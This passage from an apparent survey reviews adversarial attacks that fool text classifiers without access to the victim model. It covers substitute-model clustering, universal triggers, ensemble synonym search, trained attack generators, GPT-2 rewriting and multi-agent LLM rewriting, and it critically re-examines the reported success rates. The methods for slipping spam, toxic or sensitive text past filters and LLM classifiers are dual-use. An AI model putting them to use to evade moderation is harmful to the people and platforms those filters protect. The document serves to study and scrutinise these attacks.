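Going from 5 texts to 20 adds less than three points in every column, and going from 10 to 20 lowers the rate in three of the four. Some of this is ordinary sampling error. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each of n texts, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 27.55% of the 2,000 Emotion messages, that gives

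√(0.2755 × 0.7245 / 2000) ≈ 0.010

or one percentage point. The same attack on another 2,000 messages would usually succeed between 25.6% and 29.5% of the time. DistilBERT's dip from 30.00% to 29.30% amounts to 14 messages and needs no explanation. The rise of nearly six points on Emotion between five texts and forty is too large for this kind of error, but the rise on SST5 is only one to two points and could be noise.

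The calculation ignores chance differences in which five texts the attacker has. If half of all texts are favourable and half unfavourable, the chance that five texts drawn at random all come from the same half is 1 in 16. For ten texts, it is 1 in 512. An attacker with texts from only one half has the same problem as the spammer with only spam to cluster, and the success rate would fall across the whole test set. Attacking more texts with the same substitutes would not reveal the problem.

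Only repeated draws would show how much the success rate depends on which texts are drawn, and Wang and colleagues report a single rate for each sample size. The agreement between the two victim models is weak evidence that the draw didn't matter. The paper gives one similarity figure for both models, which suggests that both received the same altered texts, so an unlucky draw would have lowered both rates together. A tester with the data could draw five texts twenty times and report the average success rate and its spread.

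Work on other kinds of model suggests the spread could be considerable. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes an experiment with 102 image classifiers of one design, all trained on the same pictures. Two served as substitutes and the other hundred as targets. The substitutes differed only in their random starting weights, yet their adversarial examples transferred at noticeably different rates. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a similar result for translation systems. Of the attacks that worked on at least one of two systems with different random starts, only 25.2% worked on both in one subject area and 12.4% in another. Substitutes also trained on different texts would probably differ more.

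The published training settings may also explain the flat stretch. The substitute makes two passes through its texts, in batches of 32, and updates its weights once per batch. Samples of five, ten and twenty texts each fit into one batch, so all three produce two updates. Forty texts produce four, and the full SST5 set produces 140. Each update changes a weight by only about 0.00005, so two updates barely change the network.

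But changing a word should barely affect the output of a substitute that has learned so little, so it is unclear how enough candidates could reach VDBA's minimum drop of 0.35. Perhaps the runs with few texts used longer training than the published settings, or a lower threshold. Anyone trying to reproduce them would need to know whether they did.

A useful control would be to train the substitute on random pseudo-labels. Some attacks would still succeed, because replacing several words in a short sentence sometimes changes its label however the words were chosen. A test with the full set of texts is weak evidence that this share is large. Wang and colleagues replaced the language model's embeddings with one-hot vectors, which record a text's words but not their meaning. Clusters of these vectors should match sentiment only loosely, but the success rate fell by only about 1.5%. If cluster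 quality matters that little, it is less surprising that five texts work nearly as well as twenty.

### Training on related public texts

In the "one-shot" case, the attacker trains the substitutes on public texts chosen to match a single victim text. An attacker who sees "We had a lovely evening and the waiter was charming" might guess that the target rates restaurant reviews, and download a few thousand such reviews.

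The experiments tested the training step but not whether an attacker could guess what the targets classify, because Wang and colleagues already knew that both classified sentiment. They chose two public sentiment datasets to stand in for what an attacker would find. Go-Emotions has 28 labels, such as admiration, amusement and anger, and Rotten Tomatoes consists of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

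| Substitutes trained on | SST5, RoBERTa | SST5, DistilBERT | SST5, similarity | Emotion, RoBERTa | Emotion, DistilBERT | Emotion, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 victim texts | 38.51% | 46.61% | 0.905 | 33.25% | 33.30% | 0.916 |
| Go-Emotions | 39.46% | 50.36% | 0.911 | 30.15% | 33.60% | 0.932 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 40.00% | 49.82% | 0.909 | 31.05% | 32.45% | 0.927 |
| All victim texts | 45.03% | 52.08% | 0.950 | 42.05% | 43.15% | 0.949 |

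On SST5, related texts beat forty victim texts in all four comparisons, by one to four points. On Emotion, they did slightly worse in three of the four, but the attacks changed the texts less. Go-Emotions reached 50.36%, close to the 52.08% for the full SST5 set, but with lower similarity (0.911 against 0.950), as with the small samples, so the real gap is wider.

The attacker trained on Rotten Tomatoes may have seen some of the SST5 victim texts, because SST5 took its sentences from the same collection of film-review excerpts and relabelled them on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues do not report checking for shared sentences. Any overlap seems not to have helped much, since training on Go-Emotions worked about as well, but the Go-Emotions result is still better evidence that an attacker can do without the victim texts.

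### Why related texts can replace victim texts

One reason is the amount of training data. Rotten Tomatoes has 8,530 training sentences and Go-Emotions has 43,410. If the attack used all of them, the substitutes received more than 500 weight adjustments on Rotten Tomatoes and more than 2,700 on Go-Emotions, compared with four on forty victim texts. The clusters are also more stable with thousands of texts, because a few odd sentences can't move their centres far.

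The substitute must also learn something from the related texts that holds for the target, and in sentiment classification much of this is which words go with which label. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained 63 classifiers of various designs and looked for word replacements that would fool nearly all of them. One such replacement changes "brilliant" in a positive film review to "brainy", a synonym that occurred only in negative reviews in the training data. The researchers also derived replacement rules without a neural network, using only how often each word appeared with each label. On film reviews, these rules succeeded 79.0% of the time across all 63 classifiers and 45.1% of the time against BERT. The attack used no queries and could change up to 30% of the words.

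Those counts came from the classifiers' own training data, which VDBA's attacker doesn't have. But "brilliant" is a compliment in most collections of reviews, so counts from another collection might work nearly as well. The rules were less effective on news articles, which are classified by topic, succeeding 39.6% of the time across all the classifiers and 19.7% against BERT. This explanation may therefore apply less well to tasks other than sentiment classification.

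*Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) tested part of the same idea with data from a different source. Its substitute model learned which words matter most from one set of reviews, then picked the words to replace in another. After training on Yelp business reviews, it helped to cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 92.18% to 11.32%. TextFooler, which finds the important words by querying the victim model, did no better, cutting accuracy to 11.88%.

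The test covers only half of a word-substitution attack, because the attack still used the victim model to choose synonyms and made 873.5 queries per text on average. For each victim model, Hossam and colleagues report only the substitute dataset that gave the best result, which an attacker could not identify without trying several. Their attack changed 14% to 57% more words than TextFooler in all eight combinations of model and dataset. VDBA's success also holds up fairly well with related texts, but the altered texts are less like the originals.

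An attacker can also label the related texts with the victim model's probabilities, as *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021) proposes, though this requires querying the model.

An attacker with forty victim texts could train on both those texts and public data, or use the texts to check which public dataset resembles them most. The results for few texts therefore probably understate the threat to a classifier whose subject and task are easy to guess. They are a better guide to the threat when the task is unusual and no related data exists.

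### When the victim model learned from different data

In the experiments so far, the victim model was trained on the same dataset that the victim texts came from. Wang and colleagues also used SST5 sentences to attack RoBERTa models trained on other data.

| Victim model's training data | Task | Labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC6 | Type of question | 6 | 19.37% |
| Financial PhraseBank | Sentiment | 3 | 33.76% |
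| SST5 | Sentiment | 5 | 45.03% |
| Go-Emotions | Sentiment | 28 | 85.68% |

The TREC6 model sorts questions by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a person, a place or a number. None of its labels fits a sentence from a film review, but an attack still counts as a success if the label changes. When the victim texts were TREC6 questions, VDBA changed RoBERTa's label for 43.60% of them, so the low rate on film reviews doesn't mean that question classifiers resist the attack. It failed more often on film reviews presumably because turning praise into complaint doesn't affect what a question classifier is trained to detect.

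If so, the 19.37% is a rough estimate of how often VDBA's edits change a label by accident. The rate may differ for a sentiment classifier, but it is large enough to matter when interpreting the other results. For example, the 27% success rate with five Emotion texts is only about eight points higher than this estimate.

The TREC6 result also contradicts the claim in the introduction to *No Query, No Access* that VDBA keeps a success rate above 27.35% even with very few victim texts or severe inconsistency with the training data. That figure is the lowest rate from the experiments with few texts, but the lowest rate under severe inconsistency is 19.37%. Later in the paper, Wang and colleagues correctly say that success declines sharply when the attributes of the training data and the victim texts differ.

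A change of subject alone seems to reduce the attack's success less. The attack was a quarter less successful against a sentiment model trained on Financial PhraseBank, which contains sentences from financial news, than against the SST5 model. But the Go-Emotions model was also trained on texts unlike the victim texts, and the attack was nearly twice as successful against it, most likely because it has 28 labels (see "Judging whether a reported success rate is real").

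The four models differ in subject, task, number of labels and amount of training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one of them. To measure the effect of subject, a researcher could train models on reviews of films, restaurants and books, with the same five labels and equal numbers of texts. To measure the effect of a wrong guess about the task, the researcher would need a model that receives the kind of text the attacker expects but performs a different task, such as sorting film reviews by genre. The TREC6 model differs from the attacker's assumptions in both subject and task, so it is an extreme case. An attacker who has a real victim text at least knows what kind of text the model receives.

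### Transfer between other models and datasets

Before VDBA, text attacks that crossed both models and datasets had poor prospects. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, distinguished three levels of transfer: to a model of the same design trained on different data, to a different design used for the same application, and to a model that differs in both. Researchers had tried all three with text, but the attacks were much less effective away from the original model and data.

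VDBA's attacker may face the third level, but the main experiments are closer to the first. The substitute, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are all transformers, the type of neural network that BERT and its successors use.

The study by Yuan and colleagues suggests that a difference in design can halve the transfer rate even when the classifiers have the same training data. On news articles, adversarial examples made on one BERT-type model fooled other BERT-type models 39.6% of the time. Examples made on LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word after another, fooled BERT-type models only 19.0% of the time. The loss was smaller in the opposite direction. Examples from BERT-type models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, against 44.8% for examples from other LSTMs. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design would do better to train a BERT-type substitute than an LSTM.

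VDBA changed RoBERTa's label for 41.51% of articles from the same news dataset, without the training data. This does not mean the training data is useless, because VDBA picks the most promising of up to 40 candidates, whereas Yuan and colleagues sent the output of one attack on one substitute. They also counted only examples that had already fooled the substitute, while VDBA's rate covers all the texts. Transfer improved when they attacked several substitutes at once, though the gains were smaller beyond six models.

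Other researchers have tested attackers who work from different data without seeing the target's outputs. *Learn2Weight* (2022) describes an attacker who makes adversarial examples in a similar subject area and transfers them to the target, which then performs poorly. *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (2021) is about protecting writers from models that infer personal facts from their style, when the writers can access neither the models nor their data. Its word-replacement method learned from weakly labelled texts, whose labels come from a quick and error-prone source, but still pushed the target models' performance below chance. Removing clues about the author would only have reduced the models to guessing, so the replacements must also have added misleading clues, and rough labels from other data were good enough to find them.

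## Attacking when only the task is known

VDBA's attacker needs some victim texts, or at least one to show what kind of public data to look for. An attacker can also prepare everything before seeing any victim text, knowing only the target's task, such as detecting spam or rating reviews. The preparation has to produce something general: an edit that works on any text, a set of substitute models, or a program that rewrites any text it receives. Researchers have reported high success rates with all three. In many of their tests, though, they trained the substitute on the victim model's training dataset, which an attacker who knows only the task would not have.

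### One edit for every text

A universal trigger is a short string of words that changes a classifier's output when someone puts it in front of almost any text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found such triggers using the gradients of models they controlled. For a wrong label ỹ and a collection of texts x, they looked for the trigger

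t = arg min (average over x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)))

where L measures how far the model's output is from ỹ. The search starts by putting "the the the" in front of a batch of favourable film reviews. The gradients give an estimate, for every word in the vocabulary, of how much it would raise the probability of "negative" in each of the three places. The search tries the most promising words on the model, keeps the best combinations and moves on to another batch.

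The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on favourable reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Wallace and colleagues had barred words with an obvious sentiment, so the trigger did not work by adding openly negative words. Accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

They also tested transfer on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, searching for words with two models and trying them on a third. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence cut the third model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50% on pairs where the second sentence does follow. "Championship" lowered it nearly as far, to 0.77%, and a reader is less likely to take that word as a denial, which would change the correct answer.

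All three models were trained on the same dataset, SNLI. Wallace and colleagues found that the triggers matched known biases in it, meaning words that happen to occur more often with one label. A model trained on other data may not have these biases, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work if the attacker had to search with different data.

A nonsense phrase at the start of every message is also easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to readers. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) used grammatical patterns and a language model to find triggers that read like ordinary phrases. Their triggers reduced accuracy on favourable reviews from 91% to as little as 4%. But they did not bar sentiment words, and one of their triggers is "irredeemably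 disgusting garbage". A favourable review that opens with those words is at best mixed, so the classifier is not clearly wrong to call it negative.

### Examples made on one model and sent to others

The SemAttack paper includes an early test of an attack without queries to the target. Wang and colleagues altered SNLI sentence pairs to fool a BERT classifier, then sent them unchanged to two DeBERTa models, which are newer, larger and more accurate. Misspellings alone fooled the larger DeBERTa 90.5% of the time. The full attack, which also uses synonyms and words that BERT treats as similar, fooled it 82.7% of the time.

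These rates are hard to square with the results on BERT itself, where the misspelling version had succeeded on only 21.2% of pairs and the full version on 92.6%. An attack would not normally work four times as often on a stronger model that it was not designed for. The likeliest explanation is that the researchers sent only the pairs that had already fooled BERT. In that case, the success rate over all pairs would be about

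0.212 × 0.905 = 19% for misspellings, and 0.926 × 0.827 = 77% for the full version

which reverses their order. Even 77% is high, but the BERT and DeBERTa classifiers had all learned from SNLI, so this attacker had the victim model's training data.

### Searching on four substitutes at once

*SEP-Attack*, presented at the Web Conference in April 2026, replaces words with synonyms that work against four substitutes of different designs. For the correct label y, it gives an altered text x̃ the score

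δ(x̃) = Σ wₙ × (Pₙ(y) − Pₙ(the most probable other label))

where Pₙ is the probability from substitute n and wₙ is its weight. A negative score means that the substitutes, taken together, misclassify the text. The weights matter because the attacker does not know which substitute the victim model most resembles. The made-up margins below are for two replacements of "hates" and two substitutes.

| Replacement | Margin, substitute 1 | Margin, substitute 2 | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
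|---|---|---|---|---|
| loathes | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| abhors | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

The first set of weights favours "loathes" and the second "abhors". SEP-Attack runs the search with four sets of weights, chosen to differ from one another, so that at least some candidates suit the victim model. For each set, it does the following:

1. Replace words in rough order of importance, as in an ordinary word-substitution attack, until the text is further from the original than the rules allow (a distance of 0.20, when the limit is 0.15).
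2. Put original words back, each time choosing the one whose return leaves the lowest score, until the text is within the limit.
3. Repeat both steps ten times and keep each result.

Going past the limit and then returning corrects for bad importance scores. A word that looked important in the original text may no longer matter once its neighbours have changed, and the second step can restore the original word.

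This gives up to 40 candidates, the same number as VDBA. To rank them, SEP-Attack replaces a few more words in each with close synonyms and averages the scores of the resulting texts. A candidate that stops working after one such swap probably depends on a quirk of the substitute models. SEP-Attack then sends the ten best candidates to the victim model and succeeds if any of them fools it.

| Dataset | Task | SEP-Attack on BERT | Best earlier transfer attack on BERT |
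|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentiment, short film reviews | 70.2% | 38.0% |
| AG | News topics | 58.8% | 22.4% |
| Yelp | Sentiment, business reviews | 93.0% | 42.7% |
| IMDB | Sentiment, long film reviews | 99.1% | 37.4% |

The new search seems to account for most of the improvement. With random weights, the rate on AG was still 57.3%, and without the final ranking it was 58.4%. On Yelp, the ranking probably adds 0.3 points. A table on the contribution of each part implies more than six, because it gives 99.1% for the complete attack. But three other tables give 93.0%, and 99.1% is the IMDB figure, so this is probably a copying error.

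The substitutes and victims in that table appear to share their training data, as in the SemAttack test. A test on the sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud is more relevant to an attacker who knows only the task, because its substitutes were not built to match the services. SEP-Attack succeeded on 64.1% of Yelp reviews against Alibaba and 75.3% against Google. The researchers drew 100 reviews, and the percentages are consistent with the services having originally classified 92 and 97 of them correctly, so each rate could be off by nine or ten points. Even so, the success rates are only moderately lower than against BERT, by 18 to 29 points.

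They also attacked three language models used as classifiers: GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. These models were released between 2022 and 2024 and have since been superseded. The attacks succeeded 64% to 73% of the time on Yelp and 32% to 42% on news topics. Sentiment was easier to attack than topic, as it was with the word-replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues.

The altered texts do not always keep the original meaning. In one IMDB example, "good" performances became "adequate" and an "engaging" story became "implicate". The researchers limited the distance from the original but reported no similarity scores.

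### A generator trained on earlier attacks

An attacker can train a program to imitate successful attacks instead of searching afresh for every text. In *CT-GAT*, Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained BART, a language model that had learned to restore damaged sentences, on pairs of an original text and a version that had fooled some classifier. The pairs came from a public collection covering six datasets for sentiment analysis and the detection of abusive language. Many different attacks on three classifier designs had produced them. Na and colleagues put the number of pairs at 1.5 million.

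After training, the generator takes any text and writes an altered version, with synonyms, misspellings or both. It needs no substitute model and no knowledge of the target. It requires even less than the other attacks in this section in that the target's task need not be one it was trained on.

Its tests did use queries, however. The generator can write many versions of the same text, and Lv and colleagues sent them to the victim model until one fooled it.

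| Target | Dataset | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | Founta | 99.3% | 39.0 |
| Sensitive information | EDENCE | 88.0% | 19.1 |
| Sensitive information | FAS | 86.8% | 26.9 |
| Spam | SpamAssassin | 14.8% | 59.4 |
| Spam | Enron | 4.2% | 38.8 |

CT-GAT's success on the sensitive-information datasets is the best evidence that the attack transfers to new tasks, since its training pairs included no data of that kind. Much of this success comes from misspellings. A version trained only on word replacements succeeded 53.0% of the time on EDENCE and 42.0% on FAS. DeepWordBug, which alters characters and learns nothing from other tasks, reached 79.9% and 77.6% at its stronger setting, but it left the texts far less similar to the originals.

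Lv and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a second task. They trained the word-only generator on three abusive-language datasets, then added three sentiment datasets, and attacked three abusive-language detectors. With the sentiment data, the success rate rose from 70.5% to 73.8% on the first detector, from 94.8% to 95.8% on the second and from 46.8% to 52.0% on the third. These gains are small, and extra training data of any kind might have produced them. More varied training data can also hurt, since a generator trained on only one abusive-language dataset had reached 85.5% on the third detector.

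When Na and colleagues later allowed CT-GAT ten queries per text, it succeeded on only 4.1% of EDENCE sentences, far below the earlier 88.0%. The query limit alone doesn't explain the drop. If the generator draws its versions in the same way each time, the first ten queries should produce at least as many successes as any later ten. At 4.1 points for every ten queries, reaching 88% would take more than 200 queries, but Lv and colleagues report an average of 19. Either the later copy of CT-GAT was weaker, or the original changed texts more heavily after each failure. This uncertainty also affects the comparison between CT-GAT and Q-FAKER.

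### Rewriting half of the text

Q-FAKER does avoid querying the target. Na and colleagues start from the language model GPT-2 and add a small classifier, with about 1,000 trainable parameters, that takes GPT-2's internal state as input. They train only this classifier, using a different dataset for the same task as the target's. For example, to attack a spam filter trained on the Assassin dataset, they train on Enron emails.

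The attack keeps the first half of a text and has GPT-2 write a new second half. Take "We had a lovely evening and the waiter was charming". GPT-2 receives "We had a lovely evening" and has five words to add. Before it chooses each word, the attack changes GPT-2's internal state h ten times, in the direction that most increases the small classifier's error L:

h ← h + 0.06 × ∇L / ‖∇L‖

The steered model will tend to prefer words that make the sentence look less positive, and might produce "We had a lovely evening before the soup arrived cold". To keep the text fluent, the attack combines the steered model's probability for each word w with that of ordinary GPT-2:

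p(w) ∝ p_ordinary(w)^0.03 × p_steered(w)^0.97

With these exponents, the ordinary model has little influence. Suppose the steered model gives two words a probability of 0.05 each, and ordinary GPT-2 gives the first 0.20 and the second 0.0001. The words' combined weights are 0.052 and 0.041, respectively, so a 2,000-fold difference in the ordinary model's probabilities changes the combined weight by only about a quarter.

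The steering may not matter much either. On Jigsaw, a dataset of toxic comments, Na and colleagues found that giving the steered model more weight raised the success rate only slightly. If the effect stays small down to a weight of zero, where unmodified GPT-2 writes the second half, most successes come from replacing half of the text. A tester could check this by letting unmodified GPT-2 finish each text and comparing the success rates.

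### Why spam filters resisted and sensitive-information filters did not

Q-FAKER's success rate against BERT classifiers varied enormously:

| Victim model's dataset | Average length in words | Texts used to train the substitute | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDENCE, sensitive information | 22 | 33,814 | 54.6% |
| FAS, sensitive information | 29 | 51,098 | 43.3% |
| Assassin, spam | 309 | 16,159 | 5.1% |
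| Enron, spam | 312 | 2,081 | 0.7% |

Spam filters may resist the attack partly because emails are long. The attack leaves about 155 words of an average email untouched, which is often enough to recognise spam, but only 11 words of an EDENCE sentence. SEP-Attack can change words anywhere, and it did best on the longest reviews, so length alone does not protect a text. CT-GAT can also change words anywhere, but it did badly on spam, even with dozens of attempts. None of the other attacks that Lv and colleagues tried on the two spam datasets exceeded a 6.5% success rate. So spam filters probably have some further advantage, perhaps that spam differs from ordinary mail in many ways at once.

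The substitutes for the spam filters also had less training data. The one used against the Enron filter was trained on 2,081 emails, compared with tens of thousands of sentences for the other task. The smaller training set may not have mattered, since the substitutes had so few parameters, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

The attack may also have changed the correct label. A sentence may contain sensitive information because of a single name, date or decision. If that detail is in the second half, the attack removes it, and the classifier is right to stop flagging the sentence. This is less likely with spam, because a spam email with a new ending is usually still spam.

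Q-FAKER's success also depends on the victim model. Against a simpler classifier trained from scratch, it succeeded on 23.5% of Assassin emails and 64.6% of FAS sentences. Against four language models from 2023 and 2024, since superseded, that were used as classifiers, it succeeded on 3% to 13% of the emails. On HSOL, a set of toxic messages averaging 14 words, it succeeded about 43% of the time against three of those models and 8.8% against the fourth. Spam was harder to attack in every case, so the pattern is not limited to BERT.

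Cutting the spam emails to 25 words and repeating the attack would show how much of the gap is due to length. Training every substitute on 2,000 texts would show how much is due to the amount of training data.

### Whether the rewritten text means the same

In the published procedure, GPT-2 doesn't receive the second half of the original, so it can preserve that half's meaning only by chance or because the first half makes it predictable. In one example from the Q-FAKER paper, the new sentence keeps the names of two people and their company but not the office they belonged to.

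Similarity scores reflect this loss. Q-FAKER scored 0.75 on one dataset of product reviews and between 0.53 and 0.57 on three other datasets. Two word-substitution attacks scored between 0.76 and 0.85 by the same measure on all four datasets. Lowering the share of original text below half raised Q-FAKER's success rate but sharply reduced similarity.

Human readers judged the altered texts more favourably. Four of them compared 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets, FAS and one that the paper calls HSOL in its text and Assassin in its results table, and rated the preservation of meaning at about 3.8 out of 5. They assigned the correct label to 82% of the altered FAS sentences, compared with 84% of the originals, and found the altered ones slightly more natural. This counts against the idea that the classifier was right to change most of the labels it changed. With a success rate of 43%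 on FAS, many of the changes could still have been justified, because the readers' overall accuracy doesn't show how they labelled the sentences whose predicted labels changed.

CT-GAT reports a similar check on 40 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets. Five readers judged the meaning essentially unchanged in 56% of answers for FAS and 64.5% for toxic messages. For the toxic messages, 16.5% of answers said the altered version was no longer toxic, so CT-GAT's 99.3% success rate there counts some texts that the classifier labelled correctly.

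Replacing the second half of a message may not matter to an attacker who wants to get any abusive message past a filter, but an attacker who needs to deliver particular information loses whatever that half contained.

### Changes written by a large language model

A larger language model can rewrite a text from instructions alone, with no training. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), Sultana, Rashid and colleagues divided the work into four roles. One model explains why the target gave its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks that the result is similar to the original. The process repeats for up to eight rounds, and each round queries the target for its label. With GPT-4o as both attacker and target, the attack succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts across five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. GPT-4o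 dates from 2024, and newer models have replaced it.

Sultana and colleagues ran a transfer test that is relevant to an attacker who can't query the target. They sent the texts that had succeeded to other classifiers that had played no part in the attack. Those made with GPT-4o fooled the new classifiers 68% to 100% of the time. As with SemAttack, these rates leave out the texts that failed in the initial attack. Counting those as failures lowers the rates to between 44% and 97%, which is still high for classifiers the attacker had never queried.

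Such good transfer could also mean that the attacks changed the texts' true labels. Sultana and colleagues looked through the altered texts and found that toxic comments had often become milder, spam had often lost its links and telephone numbers, and some of the false news had become openly fictional. If a text is no longer toxic, every good classifier will change its label, and the text will seem to transfer perfectly. The same caution applies to Q-FAKER, whose success rates stayed the same or rose on most of the other classifiers that Na and colleagues tried. Transfer between classifiers is therefore weak evidence of an attack's quality unless people have checked that the altered texts still deserve their original labels.

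### What the preparation costs

| Attack | Data needed beforehand | Training | Feedback from the target in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal trigger | Labelled texts for the task | One or more classifiers, then one search | None in the transfer test |
| SEP-Attack | Labelled texts for the task | Four classifiers | Labels for up to ten versions |
| CT-GAT | 1.5 million adversarial pairs | 406 million parameters | Labels until a version works |
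| Q-FAKER | Labelled texts for the task | About 1,000 parameters | None |
| Attack by Sultana and colleagues | None | None | Labels for up to eight rounds, none in the transfer test |

Q-FAKER needs fewer than the 200,000 examples that Na and colleagues report. That figure seems to cover the training sets of all eight datasets, which total 185,295 texts. An attack on one classifier uses only one of these sets, and the smallest has 2,081 texts. CT-GAT's pairs would take a lot of resources to produce, but Lv and colleagues took them from an existing collection, and one trained generator can be used against any number of targets.

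Some of the computation and money is spent later, on each text. SEP-Attack took about 21 seconds on a news item and 245 seconds on a Yelp review, apparently per text, on data-centre hardware. Q-FAKER has to make about 1,500 small changes to GPT-2's state for a 300-word email. The method of Sultana and colleagues cost 7 cents per text with GPT-4o, and a simpler version with fewer roles cost 1.5 cents, so 2,000 texts would cost $140 or $30.

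None of this would stop a determined attacker when the task is common. When the labels are a company's own and no public dataset exists, the attacker could still use CT-GAT or a large language model, though the language model would need some description of what the labels mean.

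## What a few queries to the victim model add

An attacker who can send a hundred texts to the victim model learns which of them the model treats alike. CEMA, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2025, uses all its queries for this purpose. On two datasets, it changed the victim model's label for 59.60% to 80.80% of texts with 100 queries in total. VDBA, which makes no queries, changed the label for 42% to 52% of texts on the same datasets. The attacks also differ in several other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the 100 outputs.

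### How CEMA works

Wang and colleagues designed CEMA for services that return several outputs for each text, such as a sentiment label, an emotion label and a translation. The attack applies the coarse-label hypothesis to all the outputs at once. In their example, the three tasks are to decide whether the animal in a picture is a mammal, whether it can fly, and how many legs it has. A change that makes a cat pass for a bird should make all three answers wrong.

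The attack has seven steps:

1. Send 100 auxiliary texts to the victim model, once each, and record the outputs.
2. Convert each text and each of its outputs into embeddings, and join these end to end into one long list of numbers.
3. Split the joined lists into two clusters.
4. Train a substitute model to predict the cluster number from the text alone.
5. Run three existing attacks on the substitute, and discard any altered text whose similarity is below 0.8.
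6. Train more substitutes, each on a random 80% of the texts and their cluster numbers.
7. Keep the altered text that fools the most substitutes.

In the main experiments, the 100 auxiliary texts were also victim texts. Wang and colleagues trained six substitutes on one graphics card. Each took about four minutes, so the preparation took less than half an hour.

The second step is where the queries help. VDBA's clusters can follow the wrong property, such as the genre of a film instead of the reviewer's opinion. Suppose the text embeddings place comedies and horror films 0.8 apart, but favourable and unfavourable reviews only 0.3 apart. Clustering would then split the reviews by genre. If the embeddings of the labels "positive" and "negative" are 1.0 apart, joining them to the text embeddings increases the distance between the two kinds of opinion to

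√(0.3² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.04

which is more than the distance between genres, so the clusters now follow opinion. Wang and colleagues join texts and labels in the same way in TDOA.

Translations help less than labels. A translation has nearly the same meaning as the text, so its embedding mostly repeats what the text's embedding already contains. Labels do more to align the clusters with the distinctions that the victim model makes.

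### Choosing a candidate by vote

VDBA ranks its candidates mainly by how far each one lowers a substitute's probability for the original cluster. CEMA counts how many substitutes each candidate fools and uses the fall in probability only to break ties:

score = number of substitutes fooled + drop

The drop is always less than 1, so fooling one more substitute outweighs any difference in probability. The table shows three invented candidates, with VDBA's score for comparison.

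| Candidate | Similarity | Drop | Substitutes fooled, out of six | CEMA's score | VDBA's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.80 | 3 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5 | 5.50 | 2.40 |
| C | 0.94 | 0.40 | 5 | 5.40 | 2.14 |

VDBA would choose A, which has a large effect on one substitute but no effect on half of the others. CEMA would choose B. A vote tests transfer more directly, because a candidate that depends on one model's quirks will usually fail on the rest.

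Voting protects against chance errors in training any one model, but the voters are still similar. Any two share at least 60 of their 80 training texts, and 64 on average. They also learn the same cluster numbers, so voting can't correct a bad clustering. If the clusters follow genre, for example, a candidate can win every vote by changing its apparent genre.

### Results with 100 queries

Each victim system combined a translation model with two classifiers, one trained on SST5 and one on Emotion, and every text went to both classifiers. System A used DistilBERT classifiers and system B used RoBERTa.

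| Victim texts | System | SST5 classifier | Emotion classifier | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST5 | A | 73.57% | 62.27% | 0.934 |
| SST5 | B | 75.66% | 64.01% | 0.927 |
| Emotion | A | 80.80% | 65.40% | 0.926 |
| Emotion | B | 60.40% | 59.60% | 0.931 |

The rows for Emotion texts use the labels in the paper's appendix. The main results table lists both classifiers in those rows as Emotion classifiers, which can't be right if each system had one Emotion classifier and one film-review classifier. It is therefore unclear whether the headline figure of 80.80% comes from a classifier trained on Emotion texts or from one trained on film reviews and applied to Twitter messages. The SST5 rows are consistent throughout the paper, so they are safer to use in comparisons.

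Wang and colleagues measured the damage to translations with BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. CEMA reduced BLEU to between 0.14 and 0.23 on two freely available translation models, and between 0.15 and 0.35 on the commercial services of Baidu and Alibaba. It had the lowest score in seven of eight comparisons with attacks designed for translation. BLEU overstates the damage if the reference is the translation of the original text, because even a perfect translation of "Mike abhors this unpalatable food" would share few words with a translation of "Mike hates this awful food".

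The count of 100 queries is also right only if one query returns every output. Baidu and Alibaba are separate services, so an attacker would have to send the 100 texts to each, making 200 requests.

CEMA was much less successful against language models. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both 2024 models that have since been superseded, to label each text and translate it into French and Chinese. CEMA changed GPT-4o's label for 32.05% of Emotion texts and 38.63% of SST5 texts, and Claude's for 36.80% and 37.12%. Deleting the last letter of 40% of the words, which requires no queries, changed 14% to 18% of the labels. BLEU scores for the translations fell to between 0.25 and 0.39.

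### From 10 queries to 2,000

The appendix to the CEMA paper repeats the attack with five query budgets. The last column below is the average over all eight combinations of texts and classifiers.

| Queries in total | SST5 texts, DistilBERT SST5 classifier | SST5 texts, RoBERTa SST5 classifier | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.38% | 59.28% | 43.1% |
| 50 | 63.71% | 71.69% | 60.2% |
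| 100 | 73.57% | 75.66% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 83.04% | 84.16% | 76.9% |
| 2,000 | 87.56% | 86.46% | 80.7% |

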